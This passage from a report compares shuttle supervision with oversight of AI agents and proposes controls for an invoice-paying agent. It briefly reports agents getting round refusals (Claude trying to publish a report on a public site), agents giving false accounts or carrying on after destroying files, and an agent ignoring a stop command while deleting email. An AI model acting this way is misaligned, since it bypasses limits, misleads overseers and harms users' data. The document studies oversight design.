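| Zurich Airport, from September 2026 | Nobody at first; airport employees were to ride later | Monitored from a remote cockpit and could take control |
| Stavanger, approved in April 2026 | Passengers and a helper who did not drive | Monitored, answered requests for help and approved some manoeuvres |
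| Atlanta, from June 2026 | Passengers and an attendant who could drive | Stayed in contact with the attendant |

Tampere is the clearest case. *Tampere advances remote-controlled autonomous mobility through metaCCAZE* (Hanß) describes a consistent, predictable 1.2 km route from a tram stop to a residential area. The buses ran with a safety driver from November 2025 until the change in June. Remote staff now have live video, lidar data and tools for adjusting the route. *Driverless robot bus* (Tamminen, 2026), an article for the city, adds that passengers can make an emergency call and that the centre has a permanent audio and video link to the bus.

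The service makes up for the missing operator partly by relying more on passengers and other road users. Passengers must stay seated with their belts fastened, and the city advises other road users to keep a safe distance because the bus may stop very quickly. Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) gives a top speed of 25 km/h and notes that the bus has neither a ramp nor a wheelchair space. On Treasure Island, the operator put out the ramp by hand. The London committee worried that older and disabled passengers would lose this kind of help, and it heard no convincing plan for protecting people from assault or responding to a medical emergency in a driverless vehicle.

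Zurich Airport's two shuttles have nobody on board either, but they run on the airport's premises. *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle* (Borrás, 2026) reports that the first trips in September carried no passengers and that the airport expected employees to start riding after about four weeks.

Stavanger's bus drives in heavier traffic and has kept more human involvement. Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) calls it the first self-driving bus in Europe to run without a safety driver, but reports that an official would still ride along to help passengers and deal with unforeseen problems. The bus also needs the control centre's permission to change lanes or overtake, so some of the driver's work has moved to the control centre and some stays with the official on board. The bus is approved for only selected sections of the route, according to Urban Transport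 Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed*.

The transport authority in Gothenburg gave up its city-centre pilot after a tram hit its automated bus in May. Tu.no's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss* quotes the project manager as saying that traffic there is too complex for the current technology.

The reports on Tampere, Stavanger and Atlanta give no supervision ratio. They also omit the figures needed for the workload formula: how often the vehicles request help, how long they wait and how long each intervention takes. The fleets are also too small to test the larger ratios. Zurich has two shuttles, so its supervisor cannot have watched more than two. CIVITAS reports that three more vehicles will soon join Tampere's fleet, which would make it possible to measure how waiting times change as one person supervises more vehicles.

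## Whether the shuttle evidence carries over to AI agents

The case for learning about AI agents from shuttles is an argument by analogy, and it has four premises:

1. Both kinds of system leave a person to handle what the system cannot.
2. Most calls for help come from a system that is stuck, not from one that is in danger.
3. Rare serious failures look like routine operation until late.
4. Human attention and skill have the same limits in both jobs.

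If a premise fails, the shuttle findings that depend on it fail too, but others may survive.

Agents leave a record of nearly everything they do, so researchers can test these premises against actual use. The largest published dataset comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that other organisations built on Claude. Nearly half of those actions were also software engineering, so the results mostly describe programmers. Claude did the classifying, so the results also depend on one company's model to interpret what happened.

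### Premise 1: a person handles what the system cannot

Most agents in use still rely heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues. Of these systems, 68 per cent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

The shuttle evidence may not fully carry over to AI agents, because supervising an agent is a much wider job than riding in a shuttle. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. Shuttle operators mainly watched. Nobody had to inspect a completed trip for hidden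 mistakes, whereas an error in an agent's code may surface weeks later.

Shuttle trials did involve planning, but engineers and organisers did it before the operator stepped on board. A developer using an agent may plan and supervise the work alone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the supervisor is usually also the user, who is trying to get something done while judging whether each step is safe. The premise therefore holds while the agent is running, but shuttle logs provide almost no evidence about reviewing finished work.

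Supervising a shuttle is most like supervising an AI agent after the vehicle has stopped. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes German and Swiss rules under which a remote operator must check the manoeuvre a stopped vehicle proposes for rejoining traffic, then accept it or pick one of several variants. Similarly, Claude Code most often asks its users to choose between proposed approaches.

### Premise 2: most calls for help concern getting stuck

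Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
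| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

None of these labels mentions preventing harm, although a correction can do that, and the table leaves out about a third of interruptions.

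Only 33 per cent of the agent's stops, those caused by missing access or missing diagnostic information, look much like a shuttle's deadlock. In most other cases the agent could have guessed and carried on, unlike a shuttle stuck behind a parked van. An agent that offers two approaches, for example, stops because it doesn't know which one its user would prefer. The premise is therefore too narrow. The weaker claim that most requests for help are routine fits both records, and it is enough to support the warning from Charlotte and Munich against reading every intervention as an accident avoided.

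A bigger problem for the analogy is that a blocked shuttle waits harmlessly in the road, while a blocked agent may try another way to finish its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user refuses a request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and would have leaked it if an automated check had not stopped the attempt. An agent that seldom asks for help may therefore be coping well, or it may be finding its own ways around obstacles.

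### Premise 3: serious failures look like routine until late

In Columbus, nothing on the street indicated a steering fault. On Treasure Island, the shuttle's braking may have suggested that the software was handling the situation. These are only two cases, and the evidence from AI agents is much stronger.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account in another 11 per cent. Where a report said whether the loss was recoverable, 40 per cent of losses were at least partly permanent.

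In these reports, 83 per cent of users noticed the harm at once, but only after it had happened. An empty folder, for example, is easy to see, but by then it is too late to prevent the loss. The figure is therefore weak evidence against the premise. The sample also favours visible damage, because people cannot report what they have not noticed.

A better objection is that an agent can show a command and wait before running it, whereas the operators in Columbus had no such warning. This is a real advantage, but the text of a command does not always reveal its effect. Zhong and colleagues describe how an ordinary instruction to build a program can run a malicious component that reads the user's login keys. The approval prompt would show only the build command.

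Finished work can look just as ordinary. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, which passed the supplied tests but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Of 71 attempts with a silent defect, this many got to each stage:

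| Stage | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more by other routes, bringing the total to 28, or 39 per cent. In one task, the agent's code for a running bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Nearly everyone checked something, but many never thought of the check that would reveal the error, and in five attempts the participant produced the evidence without seeing what it meant.

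The success rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so the 39 per cent figure is weak evidence about agents in general. A more useful finding is that in 79 per cent of the misses, people rated their confidence that the solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first of its three studies, each with 12 people, one task was to work out the saving from annual aquarium passes, and participants and the agent together got it wrong in ten of 12 attempts. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

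### Premise 4: attention and skill have the same limits

A shuttle operator may have one second to react, while someone reviewing an agent's work can usually take an hour. The extra time seems to remove the limits that mattered in Columbus and on Treasure Island, but people often don't use it. In the programming experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

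Anthropic ran the most direct test of attention. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic, 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

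Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with that check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. People guarding their own files might look more carefully.

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, so they do seem to read some things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping the review when a deadline was near. Shuttle operators in Linköping did something comparable when they failed to look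 in every direction at a junction.

Human reviewers look much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action blocked 60 per cent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94 per cent of the actions the day's tasks required.

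Yan described each action in plain language, and a session took about 11 minutes. Because 39 per cent of the actions were overreach, nobody had time to get used to a stream of harmless requests. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many good ones. That is closer to ordinary work with a reliable agent, so I expect real performance to be nearer the lower figure.

Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, however. Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for the assistant, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Despite seeing fewer prompts, this group approved 67 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked to approve every action. The comparison is loose, because Yan recruited some of the people who set rules later, without random assignment, and their rules determined which actions they saw.

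Supervising an agent also depends more on knowing the work, and less on knowing the machine, than supervising a shuttle does. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. On the shuttles, experience with the machine seemed to help. Operators in Merrifield, for example, learned where theirs would brake hard. They could learn this because a shuttle repeats its faults in the same places every day, whereas an agent gets a new task each time.

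Mitchell and colleagues argue that heavy use of agents erodes this knowledge, which is Bainbridge's irony applied to office work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises older research in which operators paid less attention to more reliable systems, noticed their failures later and recovered from them less well.

Visible failures may keep people alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is a hint at most, but it fits the suggestion from Oxfordshire that operators might have supervised a more capable bus less well.

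### New and experienced users

Experience changes how people supervise agents, much as it did on the shuttles. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

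That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. Anthropic does not report how many interruptions prevented a mistake. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interruptions can evidently change for reasons that have little to do with how closely people watch.

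Step-by-step approval is becoming less common. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, where software reviews each action. The agent goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The change resembles a move from Linköping's EasyMile shuttle, which waited for approval at certain junctions, towards the city's Navya shuttle, which did not.

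### Where the analogy breaks down

A shuttle's operator had an emergency stop button, which acts on the machine directly. Telling an agent to stop may be less reliable, because the model has to interpret the instruction. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her when she told it to stop.

Even a stop that works only prevents further actions. It cannot recall an email. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible, which sounds negligible until an agent takes many of them. If such actions were spread evenly, the chance of at least one in 100 would be

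1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55 per cent

An agent that writes to customers will surely take far more irreversible actions than one that edits drafts. Most irreversible actions are harmless, but a supervisor who plans to step in once something looks wrong still needs to know which actions cannot be undone.

The speed and number of agents make them harder to supervise. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes in early 2026. People also run several agents at once. Participants testing *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for coordinating coding agents, ran about three. Shuttles that need help stop and wait in a queue for the supervisor, while agents can keep producing work that nobody has reviewed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that supervisors can be overloaded in this way, without anyone noticing, long before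 anything fails.

A shuttle operator could also look out of the window, whereas the supervisor of an agent often sees only what the agent reports. In one of the browser tests by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping basket, although the basket held two. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people watch agents use websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising an agent, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's path, noticed less of the rest of the page and missed quick actions.

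The reasons for a shuttle's behaviour could also be unclear, as with the unexplained stops in Merrifield, but the behaviour itself was visible from the street. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Were the shuttles just bad machines?

A sceptic could accept all four premises and still dismiss the shuttle evidence, because the shuttles could not steer around a parked van and some braked for leaves. Their logs may show only what it is like to supervise poor automation.

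More advanced vehicles still rely on people. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites an assurance to American lawmakers that remote staff advise driverless vehicles only when asked, so the vehicles still request advice. The EasyMile shuttle in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* is weaker evidence of a continuing need for people. It ran on newer Level 4 software and still carried a safety operator, but the law required one regardless.

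The objection holds for the rates and causes of disengagements. The rate of one every three hours is specific to a Navya shuttle on a particular island, and is no basis for planning the supervision of agents. The objection applies much less to findings about the human operators. They missed glances because of how people look at a road, and better lidar would not make them react faster. The agents in the 2026 studies were also far more capable than any shuttle, yet their supervisors still missed errors.

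There is a stronger version, though. If a system improves enough, poor supervision may hardly matter. Suppose that an agent's dangerous commands become ten times rarer, and that its user, lulled by this, goes from missing 83 per cent of them to missing 95 per cent, the early and late figures from Anthropic's test. The number that get through still falls to about a ninth of what it was:

(0.1 × 0.95) / (1 × 0.83) ≈ 0.11

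By this count, an inattentive person supervising a good agent is safer than a careful person supervising a bad one. But the count treats all failures as equally serious. People give better agents bigger jobs and wider access, so their remaining failures may do more damage.

### Which findings transfer

| Shuttle finding | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The number of interventions does not measure the quality of the software | Yes | Users' habits, default settings and choice of tasks also change how often they interrupt |
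| An approval does not prove that anyone checked | Yes | Most testers approved a clearly dangerous command |
| A person needs warning, understanding, time, a working control and authority to intervene | Yes | An agent's user can lack any of these |
| Most interventions are routine | Largely | Agents mostly ask for choices and information, but a blocked agent may try a risky way round |
| Operators learn to act before the system does | In part | Experienced users interrupt more, but nobody has shown that they prevent more errors |
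| Stopping is the safest response to doubt | In part | Stopping an agent limits further damage but does not undo what it has done |
| The rate and length of interventions limit how many systems one person can supervise | In part | The formula covers an agent's questions but leaves out the review of finished work |
| Frequent takeovers keep the operator in practice | Doubtful | An agent's user can approve and interrupt all day without doing the underlying work |
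| Disengagements per hour or mile | No | They belong to one vehicle, route and way of counting |
| Engineers can inspect the whole route in advance | No | An agent chooses its own steps |
| The operator can see the hazard directly | Seldom | The user often depends on the agent's own account |

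## How to design oversight roles for AI agents

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle invoices from its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery record, enters it in the accounts and can pay it by bank transfer. Most invoices are routine, but the company may never recover money that goes to the wrong account. An accounts clerk supervises two copies of the agent, which each handle ten invoices an hour during office hours. All figures in this example are illustrative.

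### What the agent may do alone

In most shuttle trials, limits on speed and route reduced the harm a mistake could do, whether or not the operator noticed it. The invoice agent needs limits for the same reason.

| The agent may do this alone | It must ask first | It may never do this |
|---|---|---|
| Match invoices with orders and delivery records | Pay more than €1,000 | Add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details |
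| Pay up to €1,000 to a known supplier if all the documents agree | Pay a new supplier for the first time | Split an invoice to stay under a limit |
| Ask a supplier for a missing document | Pay an invoice that differs from its order | Change its own limits |

Each agent may also pay out up to €20,000 a day without approval. The company's payment software should enforce these limits, because an agent that is refused may look for another way to finish its task. When an invoice shows new bank details, the clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file, since fraudsters often pose as a supplier whose account has changed.

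Limits make the agent less useful. Cregger, Mahavier and colleagues (2022) report in *First in Flight, First in Automation* that fairly common weather caused many of the disengagements and suspensions at the Wright Brothers memorial. If most of the company's invoices were above €1,000, the agent would also have to stop often, and the clerk would be approving payments all day.

### A stop that leaves the accounts in order

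Stopping a shuttle was usually safe, but a hard stop injured a passenger in Columbus. Under German law, the vehicle should stop in the safest possible place.

An agent can also stop at a bad point. If the clerk halts it after it has sent a payment but before it has recorded the payment, someone may pay the same invoice again. The company therefore has to define a safe stopping state, in which no new payment can leave and the accounts show every invoice as unpaid, paid or "check with the bank". To make this possible, the software gives each payment a unique reference, records that reference before contacting the bank, and blocks any second payment that uses it.

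The definition of a safe state depends on the task. If an agent is moving customer records between databases, stopping it halfway could leave some records in neither, so the safe state might be the old database, restored from a backup.

Merrifield's shuttle had a gentle stop and a hard one, and the clerk needs both. A gentle stop lets the agent finish the current invoice but not start another. A hard stop immediately cuts off the agent's access to the bank, which may leave a half-finished payment to investigate. Neither stop should rely on sending the agent a message, because the agent may ignore it.

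Building this takes engineering time, and every stop risks late fees. Staff can pay urgent invoices by hand during a stop, but the software should still check for duplicates and enforce approvals. In Whitby, the attendant crashed the shuttle while driving in manual mode, without the safety systems that worked in autonomous mode.

### Controls ready before the first payment

The attendant in Las Vegas had neither a controller within reach nor clear permission to drive by hand in an emergency. The invoice clerk should have working controls and written permission to use them before the agent can pay anyone.

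Each morning, the agent's access to the bank stays off until the clerk has tested both ways of stopping the agent, confirmed that a deputy is available and run ten test invoices, including one that the agent should refuse to pay. This check copies the test loop that Treasure Island's shuttles had to complete before each day's service. At ten minutes a day, the check would take about 38 hours a year. The argument for it is based on the shuttle incidents, not on trials with agents.

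### Approvals, rescues and emergencies

Fox and Martelaro studied a remote operations centre where urgent alerts appeared silently in one tab among many windows. Oversight systems for agents should keep emergencies out of the queue for routine questions.

| | Approval | Rescue | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A €4,000 invoice | A scan that the agent cannot read | A payment to an account not on file |
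| What happens at once | The agent holds that payment and carries on with others | The agent sets the invoice aside and carries on | The software cuts off access to the bank |
| Who answers | The clerk | The clerk, with technical support if needed | The clerk, after an audible alarm and a phone call |
| How fast | Within two hours | By the end of the day | Within five minutes |
| If nobody answers | The request goes to the finance manager, and the invoice stays unpaid | A deputy takes over the next morning; the agent takes no new work once ten invoices are waiting | The phone system calls the deputy and then the manager, and access stays off |

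Silence does not count as approval in any of these cases. Linköping's EasyMile shuttle followed the same rule at certain junctions, where a forgotten approval caused only a delay. Most invoices can wait, because suppliers usually allow several weeks for payment. Invoices due within two days should go to the top of the clerk's list.

The approval step also has to make the clerk check the records. Operators in Linköping often did not look both ways at a junction, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The invoice clerk should therefore see the original order and delivery record, not the agent's summary of them, and type in the amount the company owes. If that differs from the agent's figure, the software blocks the payment. Typing the amount might add half a minute to each approval and would catch a wrong amount, but it would not catch a convincing fake supplier.

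The five-minute response is the expensive part because covering it around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time employees (168 hours a week divided by 40), before holidays and illness. Running the agents only in office hours avoids most of that cost, but the company still needs a deputy to cover absences and breaks. Treasure Island's shuttle service got worse when operators were absent or on a break.

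### How many agents one clerk can supervise

The workload formula for remote shuttle supervisors also works here if it includes checks of finished work. For each agent, the clerk checks one payment an hour from those the agent made alone.

| Work for each agent | Times per hour | Minutes each | Minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rescues | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Checks of finished payments | 1 | 3 | 3 |
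| Total | | | 8 |

At a load of 30 per cent, the clerk has 18 minutes an hour for this work, which is enough for two agents. A manager who counted only the rescues, the events a disengagement log records, might assign nine agents, which would give the clerk 72 minutes of work every hour.

Nine agents would also send the clerk 72 approvals a day, while two would send 16. More approvals make fatigue more likely, but keeping the queue short is not enough to make approvals reliable, since Anthropic's testers seldom refused the dangerous command even early in a session.

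Even with only two agents per clerk, this arrangement saves a lot of labour. If a person needs five minutes per invoice, 160 invoices take more than 13 hours. Supervising the agents takes a little over two hours of the clerk's day, and the rest is free for work that an alarm can interrupt.

Some days will be worse than the average. If a large supplier changes its invoice format, both agents may get stuck at once, just as a network failure would stop a whole fleet of shuttles. The limit of ten waiting invoices keeps the clerk from being overwhelmed on such a day, but it creates a backlog.

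### A log that shows how serious each event was

Logs from Charlotte and Treasure Island did not show how serious an event was. The form that Hong and colleagues designed for Merrifield is a better model. Coders filled in the first part for every event, choosing from 24 possible reasons that included "no reason" and "unable to determine". They filled in the second part only if someone's safety had been at risk. It covered what set off the conflict, whether the shuttle was wholly or partly at fault, and whether the result was a crash, a near-crash or a lesser incident.

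Trained coders did this afterwards from video. A clerk with invoices waiting needs something shorter:

- **For every event:** the software records the time, the invoice, who or what started the intervention and what the agent was about to do. The clerk picks one of about six reasons, including "don't know".
- **If money was at risk:** a colleague adds what would probably have happened without the intervention (a delay, a recoverable loss or a permanent one), and whether the agent, the clerk or the supplier made the mistake.

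A colleague fills in the second part because the clerk might otherwise have to judge their own error. The log should include approvals and early stops, which most shuttle records left out. If the clerk's part takes half a minute, the paperwork for two agents takes about ten minutes a day.

The Merrifield data did not show what the software would have done without each intervention. Recording what an agent was about to do avoids this problem. An agent's proposed payment is already in writing, so the company can later work out which interventions were necessary.

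### A channel to the people who can fix it

Merrifield's operators had no regular way to tell the manufacturer why they had intervened. Hong and colleagues recommended a regular channel between operators, organisers, police and the manufacturer. They also interviewed staff at Blacksburg Transit, a bus operator in Virginia, who said that several of the road layouts that troubled the shuttle are difficult for ordinary buses too. The manufacturer could therefore have learned about some of the shuttle's problems beforehand from bus drivers.

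Accounts clerks have similar knowledge, such as which supplier sends the same invoice twice and which one puts the total on page three. The agent's developer should ask them for it before launch, then meet them every week and reply to each serious problem they report by an agreed date.

This takes the developer's time, which a large software vendor may not offer a small customer, so the contract has to require it. The Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency learned the need for such terms when its staff spent a lot of time negotiating repairs and missed service, because the contract had not anticipated so many problems. The agency now advises others to specify recovery plans and the consequences of long interruptions in their contracts.

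People also have to feel safe reporting their own mistakes. A policy brief from Fox and Martelaro's project calls for transit workers to have ways to report problems without punishment. A clerk who expects a reprimand for approving a bad invoice has good reason to choose "don't know" as the cause.

### Practice with planted faults

Shuttle operators got practice because the shuttles kept needing help. Better AI agents will give their supervisors fewer real errors to spot, so the company has to add test errors. For example, it can mix two fake invoices a week into the 80 or so approval requests a clerk reviews, and set the payment software to block them even if the clerk approves them.

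Faults planted to test an overseer need to be realistic. Fox and Martelaro studied tests of a collision warning system on buses in Canada, as well as shuttles. The buses went no faster than 20 km/h and met one pedestrian dummy at a time, whereas real routes have several moving hazards. Drivers who braked early by instinct went against instructions meant to test their reaction time, so a test of an overseer should count stopping early as a success. For the invoice agent, planted faults should include altered bank details, duplicates with a new invoice number and deliveries that never arrived.

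Planted faults also measure whether the oversight works. If a clerk misses one fault in ten, the chance of catching 29 in a row is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7 per cent

Catching 29 planted faults in a row is good evidence that the clerk misses fewer than one in ten faults like these. At two planted faults a week, the test takes about 15 weeks. It does not show whether the clerk would catch a kind of fraud that nobody thought to plant.

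Anthropic's experiment shows that the method can find serious weaknesses. The method could also irritate staff, especially if managers rank them by the results. More frequent tests would give an answer sooner, but the clerk would start to expect them and look harder than usual.

### When to supervise less

A drop in interventions is a poor reason to relax supervision because, as in Merrifield, it may reflect the operators' skill rather than the software's. The company should instead look at what the agent proposed before anyone intervened and at the payments it made on its own.

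Suppose the company wants to raise the agent's limit from €1,000 to €2,000, and would accept one serious error per 1,000 payments. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 checked payments without a serious error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than that. The clerk checks 16 a day, so this takes about 188 working days, or nine months.

The company could speed this up by running the agent on old invoices, although these would not contain new kinds of fraud. A major update to the model weakens the earlier evidence, as a software update did for the shuttles. The calculation also assumes that the people checking payments notice the errors, so they need to be tested with planted faults too.

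Larger payments lead to larger losses even if the error rate stays the same, so it is safer to raise the payment limit first for long-standing suppliers and to restore the old limit after any serious error.

### Returning to service after an incident

After its two shuttle incidents, the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency wrote a procedure for putting a vehicle back into service. The recommended number of consecutive days of successful testing depends on the harm done and on how the automated driving system responded.

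| Response of the automated driving system | No damage or injury | Property damage only | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected, no changes needed | 1 day | 2 days | Pilot suspended |
| As expected, changes made | 2 days | 4 days | Pilot suspended |
| Not as expected, changes made | 4 days | 7 days | Pilot suspended |

The table treats harm and malfunction separately. A shuttle that malfunctions without hitting anything still needs four days of testing, while one that worked correctly but was damaged by someone else's mistake needs two. The table also assigns testing to the company and approval of the shuttle's return to the agency.

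The agency's table has weaknesses as a model. The agency does not explain how it chose the number of test days. At the service's planned 33 miles a day, seven days of testing would cover 231 miles. No failures over that distance would rule out only failure rates above about one per 77 miles, so the tests can show that a repair works but not that failures are rare. The table also has no row for the operator's response, which was part of the August collision, and its longest test period is shorter than the ten days Beep spent testing the shuttle involved.

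For the invoice agent, the columns become "no wrong payment", "wrong payment, money recovered" and "money lost". On a test day, the agent has no access to the bank and works through copies of a normal day's invoices, including several that resemble the one it got wrong. If the clerk also missed the error, he or she practises spotting similar ones before the agent returns. If money was lost, the agent is suspended until the finance manager and the developer agree on the cause, though a company might reasonably exempt very small losses from that rule.

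Seven test days would be expensive because staff would have to process 160 invoices a day by hand, nearly two people's full-time work. They would also need to remember how to do it. A company that has dismissed everyone who can do the job will be under pressure to restart the agent early.

### Article 14 and other guidance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that only pays suppliers is probably outside that class. An agent that also rated the creditworthiness of individual customers would be inside it; Leaseurope, a European leasing association, lists that as a high-risk use.

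The rules do not apply yet. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit rating, the obligations now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the previous date given in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I, they begin on 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

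The text of the European Commission's *Article 14* matches parts of the invoice design and leaves others open:

| Part of the invoice design | Rule in Article 14 |
|---|---|
| Safe stopping state | A stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state" |
| Power to refuse a payment | People must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output |
| Original documents and planted faults | People must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output |
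| Limit on workload | No number, but measures must suit the risk, autonomy and context |
| Response times, and what happens if nobody answers | None |
| Retesting after an incident | None |

A company could therefore comply with the wording and still have one clerk oversee nine agents. But the article also requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator might argue that this arrangement was not.

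The rule about automation bias is the weakest. The abstract of *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the law's focus on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The shuttle record supports this criticism, since the operating company in Las Vegas, not the manufacturer, put the horn out of the attendant's reach.

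Singapore's guidance is closer to the invoice design because it is specifically about agents. The country launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. IMDA, the government agency that wrote it, recommends human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works. Planting faults is one way to do such an audit. The framework also recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to data and tools, Computer Weekly reports. The official announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, gives making a payment as an example of an action that brings new risks.

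OpenAI's *A Practical Guide to Building Agents* (2025) similarly recommends bringing in a person when an agent fails repeatedly or is about to take a high-risk action, such as making a payment. Anthropic's coding agent now relies more on automated checks. The invoice design combines human review with automated checks, since the payment software applies fixed rules before any request reaches the clerk.

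Standards bodies may eventually fill some of the gaps in Article 14. The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, will contain both requirements and guidance and is not specific to any sector, according to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft's public enquiry in Germany closed on 7 October 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). A companion draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, covers logging. ISO/IEC is preparing international guidance on oversight for organisations of all types, which was at the enquiry stage in November 2025.

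### The case against relying on a supervisor

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people are largely unable to do the oversight the policies require. Green argues that these policies also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person overseeing the algorithm.

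Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

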